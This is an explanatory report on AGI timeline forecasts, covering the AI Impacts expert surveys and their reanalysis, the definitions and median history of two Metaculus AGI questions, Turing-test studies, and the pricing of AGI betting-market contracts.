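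Suppose a respondent gives the median answers from the table, which are a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The best-fitting gamma distribution has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at those three dates, close to the respondent's answers. It also gives probabilities for dates the respondent wasn't asked about, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40.

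The next step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose there is only one other respondent, Ben, who got the other form and gave the median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses Ben's own answers instead of a fitted curve.

| Years after the survey | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 40 | 82% | 50% | 66% |

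The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 27 years, slightly earlier than 30, the midpoint between Ann's median of 20 and Ben's of 40. The same procedure, applied to more than 1,700 respondents, produced the median of 2047.

A few enormous answers would ruin an average of the years themselves. When respondents wrote how long it would take for FAOL to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so one respondent among a thousand can't move the average probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

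### How much the analysis changes the answer

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to find out how much the forecasts depend on the choice of analysis method. He combined the HLMI and FAOL questions into a single forecast instead of reporting them separately, replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three of a person's points, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

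| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method puts the FAOL median at 2110, six years before the published date. His own method gives 2073, 26 years later than the familiar HLMI figure from the same survey.

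The curve fitting mattered least. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three points, and some of the individual fits are very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors mostly disappear in the combined result, and Adamczewski rates the effect of switching to flexible curves as minimal.

The choice between mean and median has a large effect on the forecast dates. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave probabilities close to zero, while a minority gave high ones, which pull up the mean but hardly affect the median. For dates in the far future, most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened, and a minority who are less sure pull the mean down. The median therefore rises later and more steeply, which is why the 80% date can fall from 2843 to 2103. Adamczewski has very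 low confidence that the median is an improvement, and he chose it mainly for a convenient mathematical property.

He is much surer that a forecast should show how much experts disagree. In his combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. The respondents don't seem to have realized how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

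Adamczewski would rather not publish a single median year. He prefers to summarize the results by saying that experts think full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is less quotable than "2047", but it gives planners more information, and nobody could mistake it for a consensus.

### Why the HLMI date fell by 13 years

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It was 2061 in 2016, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. Over the next year, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

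The obvious explanation is what happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released its first two Claude models. Two widely signed open letters warned about AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers surveyed in the fall of 2023 had seen far more capable systems than those surveyed in 2022, and had heard far more discussion of them.

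AI Impacts had also changed the sample by inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The form of the question can't explain the drop either. In 2023, even the half that gave later dates put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years both halves together gave in 2022.

Opinion probably did change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the 13-year shift in the median date for HLMI, from 2060 to 2047, makes the change sound bigger than it was. In the original analysis, the 2023 curve rises from 20% to 50% in the 16 years before 2047, then takes another 63 years to reach 80%. Because the curve flattens around its median, a modest rise in probability moves the median by many years. Respondents in 2022 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. If the 2023 curve bends smoothly, it gives between 56% and 74% for that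 year, and the lower part of that range is more plausible because the curve is flattening.

The FAOL curve is flatter still, and its median has moved from about 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. If opinion had stayed the same between the last two surveys, random variation would produce a difference that large among respondents who had to name a year only about once in 200 times. Still, the curve takes more than seven centuries to rise from 50% to 80%, so its median is a poor guide to when FAOL will happen.

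Forecasts for narrower achievements changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 editions shared 32 questions about particular tasks, and the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Many of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier. But the contrast also suggests that ChatGPT changed researchers' general expectations about AI more than their detailed ones.

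### Who answered, and whether they can forecast

Critics have questioned who takes the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 edition may have been biased toward alarm. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, replied to this and other complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

One complaint is that only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace answers that this is normal or better for similar surveys. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fall as mailing lists grow, and about 10% is typical for lists of more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a 4% response rate. This is a fair defense of AI Impacts' recruiting effort, which included repeated reminders and $50 payments,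 but it doesn't show that the 85% who didn't take part would have given the same answers.

The effect of nonresponse depends on how the people who answered differ from those who didn't. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people worried about AI had no special reason to open it. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who didn't respond. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

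Grace's best evidence against bias concerns the risk of human extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole sample. That is a good answer to the charge of alarmism, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates are unbiased, because people could agree about how dangerous such machines would be and still disagree about when they will arrive.

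A higher response rate also wouldn't correct for who chooses to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that AI researchers may include too many optimists about the technology. A survey could therefore measure their opinions accurately and still be wrong about AI. AI Impacts has described the same selection problem in published predictions.

The most serious objection is that publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't make anyone good at predicting dates. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the economic and political forces that affect progress. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and respondents lose nothing by being wrong. They also get none of the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought people need to develop good judgement.

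In the FAQ, Grace argues that every AI policy already depends on some guess about the future, and that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of the official who has to decide. Still, Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. This is a reasonable defense of running the survey, but it doesn't justify quoting 2047 as if it were a measurement.

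### Milestones that can already be checked

The survey's dates for HLMI can't be scored for years, but some of its narrower forecasts can be checked sooner. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Each respondent considered four tasks, which produced about 250 answers per task. Overall, respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

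Researchers expected mathematics to take much longer. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems within 27. Forecasts were no more optimistic in the December 2024 survey, where the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

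It took less than two years. AGI Society reports that in September 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and GPT-6 Astra verified it. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar Millennium Prizes. Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

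| Milestone | Edition | Date for a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | chatbots wrote competent short essays by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | not yet due |
| Work in retail | 2016 | 2031 | not yet due |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | done by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | about 2054 | done by November 2026 |

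A median of 2054 leaves some chance of an early arrival, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong. If AI had the same chance of solving such a problem every year, a median 30 years away would imply a chance of slightly under 5% in the first two years. The event was therefore a big surprise to anyone who held the typical view, though one surprise of that size could be bad luck. The journal theorems don't count as separate evidence, because a system that can solve famous open problems can also prove publishable theorems. The essay forecast is more independent, and it was also about three years too late.

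The survey's definition of "feasible" makes early arrivals much easier to prove than late ones, so the results don't establish that researchers always expect progress to be too slow. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could do it in under a year if it wanted to. One successful demonstration shows that a task has become feasible, but if nobody has demonstrated it by its predicted date, the labs may have failed or may never have tried. The mathematics forecasts may also have missed by more than the table suggests, since the problems could have become feasible up to a year before AI solved them.

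The researchers also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new home in 17 years and to prove theorems publishable in the top journals five years after that, but the theorems came first. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task comes last, and a forecaster who misjudges which tasks are hard will probably misjudge that one too. The early success in mathematics is a good reason to distrust the survey's dates, but it doesn't show that HLMI will come before 2047, because wiring a house may be the last task AI learns to do.

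## The two Metaculus questions on general AI

AI Impacts questions each researcher once, for about 15 minutes. Metaculus, a forecasting website created by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, lets people revise their forecasts at any time and scores their accuracy. Two of its questions are about when general AI will arrive, each with a different definition. In the second half of 2026, its forecasters expected an AI system to meet the easier definition around 2027 and the harder one around 2030.

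Anyone can open an account, so the forecasters are not a sample of AI researchers or a selected group of experts. They don't stake money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for medals, cash prizes and places on leaderboards. On questions that have resolved, their combined forecast is well calibrated, and it did better than 99.5% of entrants in a large public contest in 2023. But the site is only about ten years old, so this evidence doesn't include any forecasts made decades ahead. Both questions about general AI have closing dates around 2200, and forecasters may wait a very long time for their scores.

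### From individual forecasts to one date

For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve by combining up to five adjustable humps. Metaculus's community estimate is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

Its help pages include a simplified example with a yes-or-no question. Alex gives a probability of 80% and Bailey gives 60%, so the median is 70%, halfway between them. Cedar then joins with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. It would still be 60% if Cedar had given 1%, which is why one extreme forecast can't move the median much. When Bailey withdraws, the median falls to 50%, halfway between Alex's 80% and Cedar's 20%.

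Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so old ones don't keep the estimate from changing. This weighting also makes the number of forecasters misleading. The harder question has about 1,900, but a forecast last updated years ago counts for less than one made yesterday. A burst of new forecasts after a big AI release can therefore move the estimate even if most of the 1,900 don't update theirs.

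### The weak question

The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020. It requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily. Our World in Data (2023) reproduced the criteria.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | not shown |
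| Winograd schemas | score at least 90% | yes |
| SAT mathematics | reach the 75th percentile using images of the exam pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | score yes, training limit doubtful |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | not shown |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. In May 2023, Google's PaLM 2 model scored 90.9% on Winogrande, a large collection of such problems.

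The SAT is an American college entrance exam. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, around the 89th percentile. The limit on training data is harder to meet. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams, and companies rarely publish that data. Taken literally, this condition could disqualify every leading model regardless of its mathematical ability.

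*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 Atari game in which the player can go a long time without earning points, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback. A program called Go-Explore completed the first level in 2018, but it needed billions of frames of play, and 100 hours of play is only about 22 million frames. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, thinks this game is the only criterion left to meet, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model might manage it, but those games wait for the player to move, while *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires good timing.

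Mollick is too generous about the Turing test. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that last ran in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver medal, which required a program to pass for human in a text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. The criterion can still be met, but somebody would have to run another test of the same type.

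### The general question

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who writes about AI, thought up the harder question. It opened on 23 August 2020 under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its criteria need only be achievable by "at least some humans".

| Criterion | What the system must do | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio files | not shown |
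| Robotics | assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions | not shown |
| Knowledge | average at least 90% on a test covering 57 subjects | yes |
| Programming | solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt | probably able to, but no clear published score |

Dan Hendrycks led the development of the knowledge and programming tests, and later led the work on the AGI score out of 100. The knowledge test, usually called MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI's o1 model scored above 90% on it in 2024.

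This criterion used to require at least 75% in every subject as well. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, still has the older wording. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that the requirement was gone by February 2026. Forecasts from before and after the change are therefore about slightly different events, though the difference hardly matters while no robot can build the car.

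The programming criterion is awkward because it relies on APPS, an old test on which developers have mostly stopped reporting scores. Current models can almost certainly solve interview-level problems, since an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the leading university programming contest. But someone may still have to run APPS to prove it.

The model car is a one-eighth-scale Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979. The machine may have whatever arms and hands it needs, and one successful demonstration is enough. No public demonstration of a robot building such a kit is known. The robot would have to handle many small parts and recover from mistakes over a long series of steps. Companies also have little commercial reason to try, because a robot that does one factory job reliably is worth more than one that can build a model car once.

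### Machines that pass for human

AI has already passed the test that Turing described. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right in 27% of its games, far below Turing's limit of 70%. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games, about as often as they chose the people it played against.

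Both models had instructions to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and Llama 38%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, reports similar results from a follow-up test of 396 games lasting 15 minutes each, three times as long as before. Llama again won 56%, and GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4.5, won 59%. Since Llama did no worse in the longer games, the drop from GPT-4.5's 73% may be due more to the change of model than to the extra time.

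These experiments still fall well short of Barnett's criterion. The judges were students and paid online participants, and they relied mostly on writing style and the flow of the conversation. Only 12% tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, whereas Barnett's judges must ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. Barnett's judges would also have two hours, eight times as long as the judges in the longer experiment. In that time they could teach the other party a new game or return to a remark from an hour earlier. They could also ask for something that AI companies train their models to refuse.

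Metaculus administrators have also interpreted the weak question's Turing test as adversarial, because judges in past Loebner contests gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. Jones and Bergen's results are therefore strong evidence that AI can pass a casual test, but they don't settle either Metaculus question.

People detect machines more often in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogues told humans from machines 73% of the time. The video company Tavus did better in its own test, which 张 (2026) describes in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*. After a one-minute video call with its Griffin-Lite model, 26 of 54 people thought they had spoken to a human. A vendor's one-minute test is weak evidence of how a machine would do in two hours with hostile judges. A much larger study, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing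 gap* (2026), ran 72,191 short tests across six language and vision tasks. As its title indicates, the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

Tavus has limited Griffin-Lite to a few trusted testers because people mistake it for a human too easily, and the company is working on a feature that forces the model to disclose that it is an AI. Companies that want their products to disclose this have little reason to enter them in a contest where they must pass as human. The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil may produce a test with two-hour interviews by 2029, but only by text. Barnett's wording allows a "sufficiently similar" test, so Metaculus would have to decide whether a text-only test qualified.

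### One system for everything

Both questions require a "unified" system, to exclude bundles of specialized programs, so a company can't enter one program for the exam and another for the robot. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or report its progress while it builds the car. Barnett's text adds that this requirement isn't a test of introspection.

The single-system rule was a serious obstacle in 2020. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of that rule and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Today a single model can read images, write programs and hold a conversation, so the rule matters mostly for the robot. A language model could plan the assembly and pass instructions to a separate model that moves the hands. It could probably also describe what the hands were doing, as the rule requires. The criteria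 don't specify whether the two models together are one system or a bundle.

The rule may also be too easy to satisfy. *None of these indicators actually imply*, a critique of the weak question, describes a hypothetical developer who gives an existing language model extra training on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The result would be one network that could discuss its own answers, but the training would have made it good at those tasks without making it more general.

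### Who would settle a dispute

The general question can resolve in three ways. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets all four criteria, or the developers of such a system can make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them. Otherwise, a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses in good faith can decide by majority vote.

The developers' route matters because a company could resolve the question with a convincing announcement that its system can meet the four criteria, even if it had never arranged a two-hour Turing test or built a model Ferrari in public. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" didn't resolve the question because it made no claim about any of the criteria.

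Only Metaculus administrators can formally resolve a question, and Barnett's wording also leaves them to judge whether a Turing test was well designed. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and tries to follow the text as written, even when the background section suggests that the author meant something else. Administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case. Administrators can also correct a resolution that turns out to be wrong.

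Such a committee may have to meet many years after Barnett wrote the question. Metaculus appoints similar groups, called Resolution Councils, for its most important questions, and it can replace members who are no longer available. The general question's criteria don't cover what happens if Barnett is unavailable.

The official date could also be earlier than the decision. Barnett's question resolves to the day a publicly available report first described the system and its capabilities. If a committee ruled in 2029 that a system announced in 2027 had qualified, the answer would be 2027.

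### How the estimates have moved

The medians from the first years are poorly documented. *AGI Timelines* puts the general question's median at about 2060 in 2020, but this is only a rough indication, because it also gives 2031 for February 2026, when the question's own chart showed 2033. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives an undated reading with a range of 2026 to 2047, which can't be older than Manifold's launch in late 2021. The weak question's median was once 18 October 2025. That reading probably dates from before the end of 2024, because every dated reading since then gives a later median.

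The record improves from the end of 2024. The table gives medians, with quartiles in brackets where they are known.

| Date of reading | General question | Weak question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Dec 2024 | | Oct 2026 (Sep 2025 to May 2029) | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | | Metaculus |
| 30 Jun 2025 | | Feb 2027 (Nov 2025 to Dec 2029) | Metaculus |
| 5 Sep 2025 | | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to May 2030) | Metaculus |
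| 13 Oct 2025 | Oct 2033 | Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 to Mar 2031) | Metaculus |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Apr 2033 | | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 Mar 2026 | Sep 2032 | | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Metaculus |
| 26 Jul or 26 Oct 2026 | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Metaculus |
| 6 Dec 2026 | Apr 2030 | | Metaculus |

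Most of these dates are fairly secure. The Longterm Wiki copies include charts that end a day before the reading, and the October 2025 page shows news from that week. The July or October 2026 reading is harder to date because archives give different dates for it. The weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which suggests July, since that day had passed by late October. October is also quite possible, because a question can resolve to a past date and some forecasters don't update their curves. A July date would also mean that the general question's median had moved more than two years earlier within five weeks.

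The general question's median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, rose to October 2033, and then moved back to 15 April 2030. The expected wait still shrank, from about five years to less than three and a half. No system publicly met the Turing or robot criterion during 2026, so the return to 2030 reflects changed expectations or a different group of forecasters.

The weak question's median, by contrast, moved 20 months later in the 18 months between December 2024 and June 2026, so the event stayed about two years away. The December 2024 median, 14 October 2026, has passed without any system publicly meeting all the criteria. Forecasters had given the event only a 50% chance of happening by then, so the miss is no great failure. But the median's steady move later suggests that they kept underestimating how long the last criteria would take, perhaps because they were watching what AI could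 do and not whether anybody would test it.

### Too weak, or too strict?

Some forecasters think a system could meet the general question's criteria without being AGI. Manifold's market on whether the question is too weak stood at 76%, though very little play money had changed hands and the market's creator will decide the answer. The creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself might still pass. In the creator's view, a real AGI should have no fundamental limitation that stops it from running a company or developing a new drug.

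Most of the criteria support this objection. Exam questions and short programming problems don't require long projects, and AI did well on both kinds of task years before anyone could plausibly say that it matched humans on all intellectual tasks. None of the criteria requires a system to remember anything from one week to the next, so a system that stored new experiences no better than GPT-5 could still build a model car and get through a two-hour conversation.

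The Turing test is the best reply, because a judge may ask about anything. Judges who know where AI systems fail could test reasoning, learning and common sense in one conversation, and a machine that passed would have shown much more than skill at taking exams. Judges would learn much less from small talk. The difficulty of the whole question therefore depends heavily on who the judges are, but the criteria specify only their instructions.

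The opposite complaint is that the general question demands too much. Assembling a car from small parts is partly a manual task, so a system that could do every office job and every kind of science would fail if no robot hand was good enough. The Turing test can also delay resolution for reasons unrelated to intelligence, since a machine that knows more than any human has to hide it to pass. Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

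The robot criterion makes the question partly a forecast about hardware, so the question could stay open after AGI, in the plain sense, had arrived. Defenders of the criterion can answer that a truly general mind should be able to learn to use a capable pair of hands, and that Barnett allows it any hands available, but this answer works only if good enough hands exist.

Both complaints are right, because they concern different criteria. April 2030 could be too early for AGI if the judges are lenient, or too late if the robot requirement is the last to be met, and nobody knows which error is larger. It's also unclear how many of the 1,900 forecasters read the criteria closely and how many just forecast when they expect AGI, by their own definition.

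The gap between the two medians roughly shows how much longer forecasters expect the harder requirements to take. It was about six years in October 2025 and a little over three in the latest reading that includes both questions. Forecasters apparently came to expect the robot and the two-hour Turing test to follow much sooner after the weak criteria, but the estimates don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the robot.

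## Betting markets and asset prices

Traders in a betting market put up a stake, unlike forecasters on Metaculus, who compete for points and prizes. A trader who thinks the current forecast is wrong can profit by betting against it, and one who knows nothing has a reason to stay out. Some markets offer contracts on AGI. Others, such as the market for government bonds, may indirectly reveal what investors expect, because an AI that transformed the economy would change the value of bonds.

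### From a price to a curve

In May 2026, a Yes share in Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* cost 14 cents. A Yes share pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement in time and nothing if it doesn't, and a No share does the reverse. A trader who gives the announcement a 20% chance would buy Yes, expecting an average of 20 cents from a 14-cent share. A trader who gives it a 5% chance would buy No, expecting an average of 95 cents from an 86-cent share. Buying Yes pushes the Yes price up and buying No pushes it down, until nobody sees enough profit in moving it further. Polymarket therefore presents a price of 14 cents as a probability of 14%. People who bet more have more influence on that number, even if they are no better informed.

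Each contract covers one deadline, so a series of them gives a cumulative distribution of arrival dates. Manifold, whose play money is called mana (Ṁ), has contracts on AGI for every year up to 2048, all with the same criteria. This table shows some of the prices that *Will we get AGI before 2026?* listed for the series in April 2025.

| AGI before the start of | Price as a probability | Added since the row above |
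|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | |
| 2027 | 19% | 14 points |
| 2028 | 34% | 15 points |
| 2029 | 52% | 18 points |
| 2030 | 65% | 13 points |
| 2031 | 66% | 1 point |
| 2039 | 78% | 12 points |
| 2048 | 90% | 12 points |

The median was near the end of 2028, and traders left a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2047 or never. The details of the curve are less believable. It made AGI thirteen times as likely to arrive in 2029 as in 2030, for no obvious reason. It also priced "before 2038" at 79%, a point higher than "before 2039", although an earlier deadline can't be more likely to be met than a later one. A trader could have bought No on the earlier contract for 21 and Yes on the later one for 78, spending 99 for a guaranteed payout of at least 100. But the profit would have been about 1% over nearly 13 years, which may be why nobody had corrected the prices.

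### A contract that has closed

The Manifold contract on AGI before 2026 used a definition close to the plain one. It would pay if somebody created and publicly announced a system that could "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", which the description said included learning quickly and from experience. The price was 5% in April 2025, after 316 people had traded Ṁ230,000. A later copy of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* shows that it had fallen to 1.1% by November, after 341 people had traded Ṁ290,000.

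Nobody announced a system that fit the description before the deadline, so the correct resolution under the terms was No, which was also how the 2024 and 2025 versions resolved. Someone who bought No at 95 in April made about 5% in under nine months. We can't tell from the outcome whether 5% was the right price for Yes, since a forecaster who had said 1% or 20% would also have expected a No.

A few people could move the price substantially. In the spring of 2025, a single bet of Ṁ1,250 on No lowered it from 9% to 5%. For comparison, Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000 for free.

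The creator of a Manifold contract normally decides how it resolves, but the creator of this series had deleted their account. A moderator suggested borrowing the criteria of another contract. Candidates included a long Turing test with expert judges and the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do anything on a computer that a remote employee can. Several traders objected that both were too easy, because a system might pass without being able to learn from experience. They had bet on No partly because the contracts required that ability. Others wanted to cancel the contracts and return the stakes, which would have taken back profits that some traders had already made. The moderator disclosed having large bets on No.

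The argument over how to define AGI made no difference in 2025, because AI was too far from meeting any of the definitions. It will matter for later contracts, whose traders are betting partly on AI progress and partly on which definition the moderators choose.

### AGI, or an announcement of AGI

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest exchanges that take real money for bets of this kind, avoid that argument by taking bets on what companies announce. Under the rules of Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a copy of a Kalshi contract, OpenAI only has to announce that it has achieved AGI. A second Kalshi contract, which appears in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers every company and has stricter rules about wording. The company must officially and explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI"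 don't count.

| Contract | Price of Yes | Date of price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 | June 2026 |

These prices are all from before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so they don't include traders' reactions to it.

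A company can announce AGI before it has it, or have it and not announce it. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader expected OpenAI to wait for years because of a reported agreement that it needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that the contract required only a claim. Neither argument had much to do with what OpenAI's models could do. The 71% for an announcement before 2030 is therefore a forecast about corporate publicity as well as technology, not the probability of AGI itself.

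Announcements can be ambiguous too. Around the launch of Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to AGI Society. Axios reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Manifold's contract on OpenAI's claims had expired by then, but its wording counted a claim by a top executive and gave Brockman as an example, so his remark would probably have qualified. Kalshi's contract, which covers any company, requires an official statement about what the company has achieved, so a personal opinion probably would not qualify.

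Polymarket's wording is in between. It requires an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative, and it accepts both OpenAI's own information and a consensus of credible reporting as sources. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, an analysis of the contract's rules, points out that they have no tie-break for when the sources conflict. Approved users propose an outcome through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, where it stands unless somebody challenges it. There is no known report of either exchange paying out on Brockman's remarks.

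Traders have put little money into these contracts. By June 2026, Polymarket's contract for 2026 had attracted $78,000 in bets, according to ClearMarket. The 2025 version attracted $358,000 from 1,000 traders, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows its last Yes shares selling for a tenth of a cent. By comparison, Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. It also describes companies rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An insider's bet would make the price of an announcement contract more accurate, but would discourage outsiders from trading against people who may already know the answer.

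### The cost of tied-up money

Traders give up very little return by holding money in a contract that closes in a few months. Over many years, the lost return becomes large enough that the contract's price is no longer a reliable estimate of the event's probability.

Suppose that a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within nine years, that Yes costs 42 cents and No costs 58, and that a safe investment returns 4% a year. Over nine years, 42 cents in the safe investment would grow to about 60 cents, so buying Yes makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of AGI is above about 60%. The 58 cents for a No share would grow to about 83 cents, so buying No makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of AGI is below about 17%.

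Anyone whose belief is between 17% and 60% does best by keeping their money in the safe investment, so the price could stay at 42 cents even if new evidence changed the typical trader's belief from 25% to 55%.

Let q be the price of Yes and G the amount $1 would grow to with interest by the deadline. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if the buyer's probability of Yes is above q × G, and buying No only if it is below 1 − (1 − q) × G. The gap between these thresholds is G − 1 at any price. At 4% annual interest, it is four percentage points for a one-year contract and 42 for a nine-year one. After 18 years G is slightly more than 2, so at a price of 50 cents neither side is worth buying, even for someone certain of the answer.

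Prices that are low but still too high are also hard to correct. In the nine-year example, when Yes costs less than about 30 cents, No costs more than 70, and 70 cents in the safe investment would grow to about a dollar. Even a trader who knew that AGI was impossible would have no reason to buy No. A long-dated contract can therefore stay at 20% when most informed people think the chance is 5%, unless people who already own Yes shares sell. Similarly, people who are sure that AGI will come just before the deadline have no reason to buy Yes above about 70 cents.

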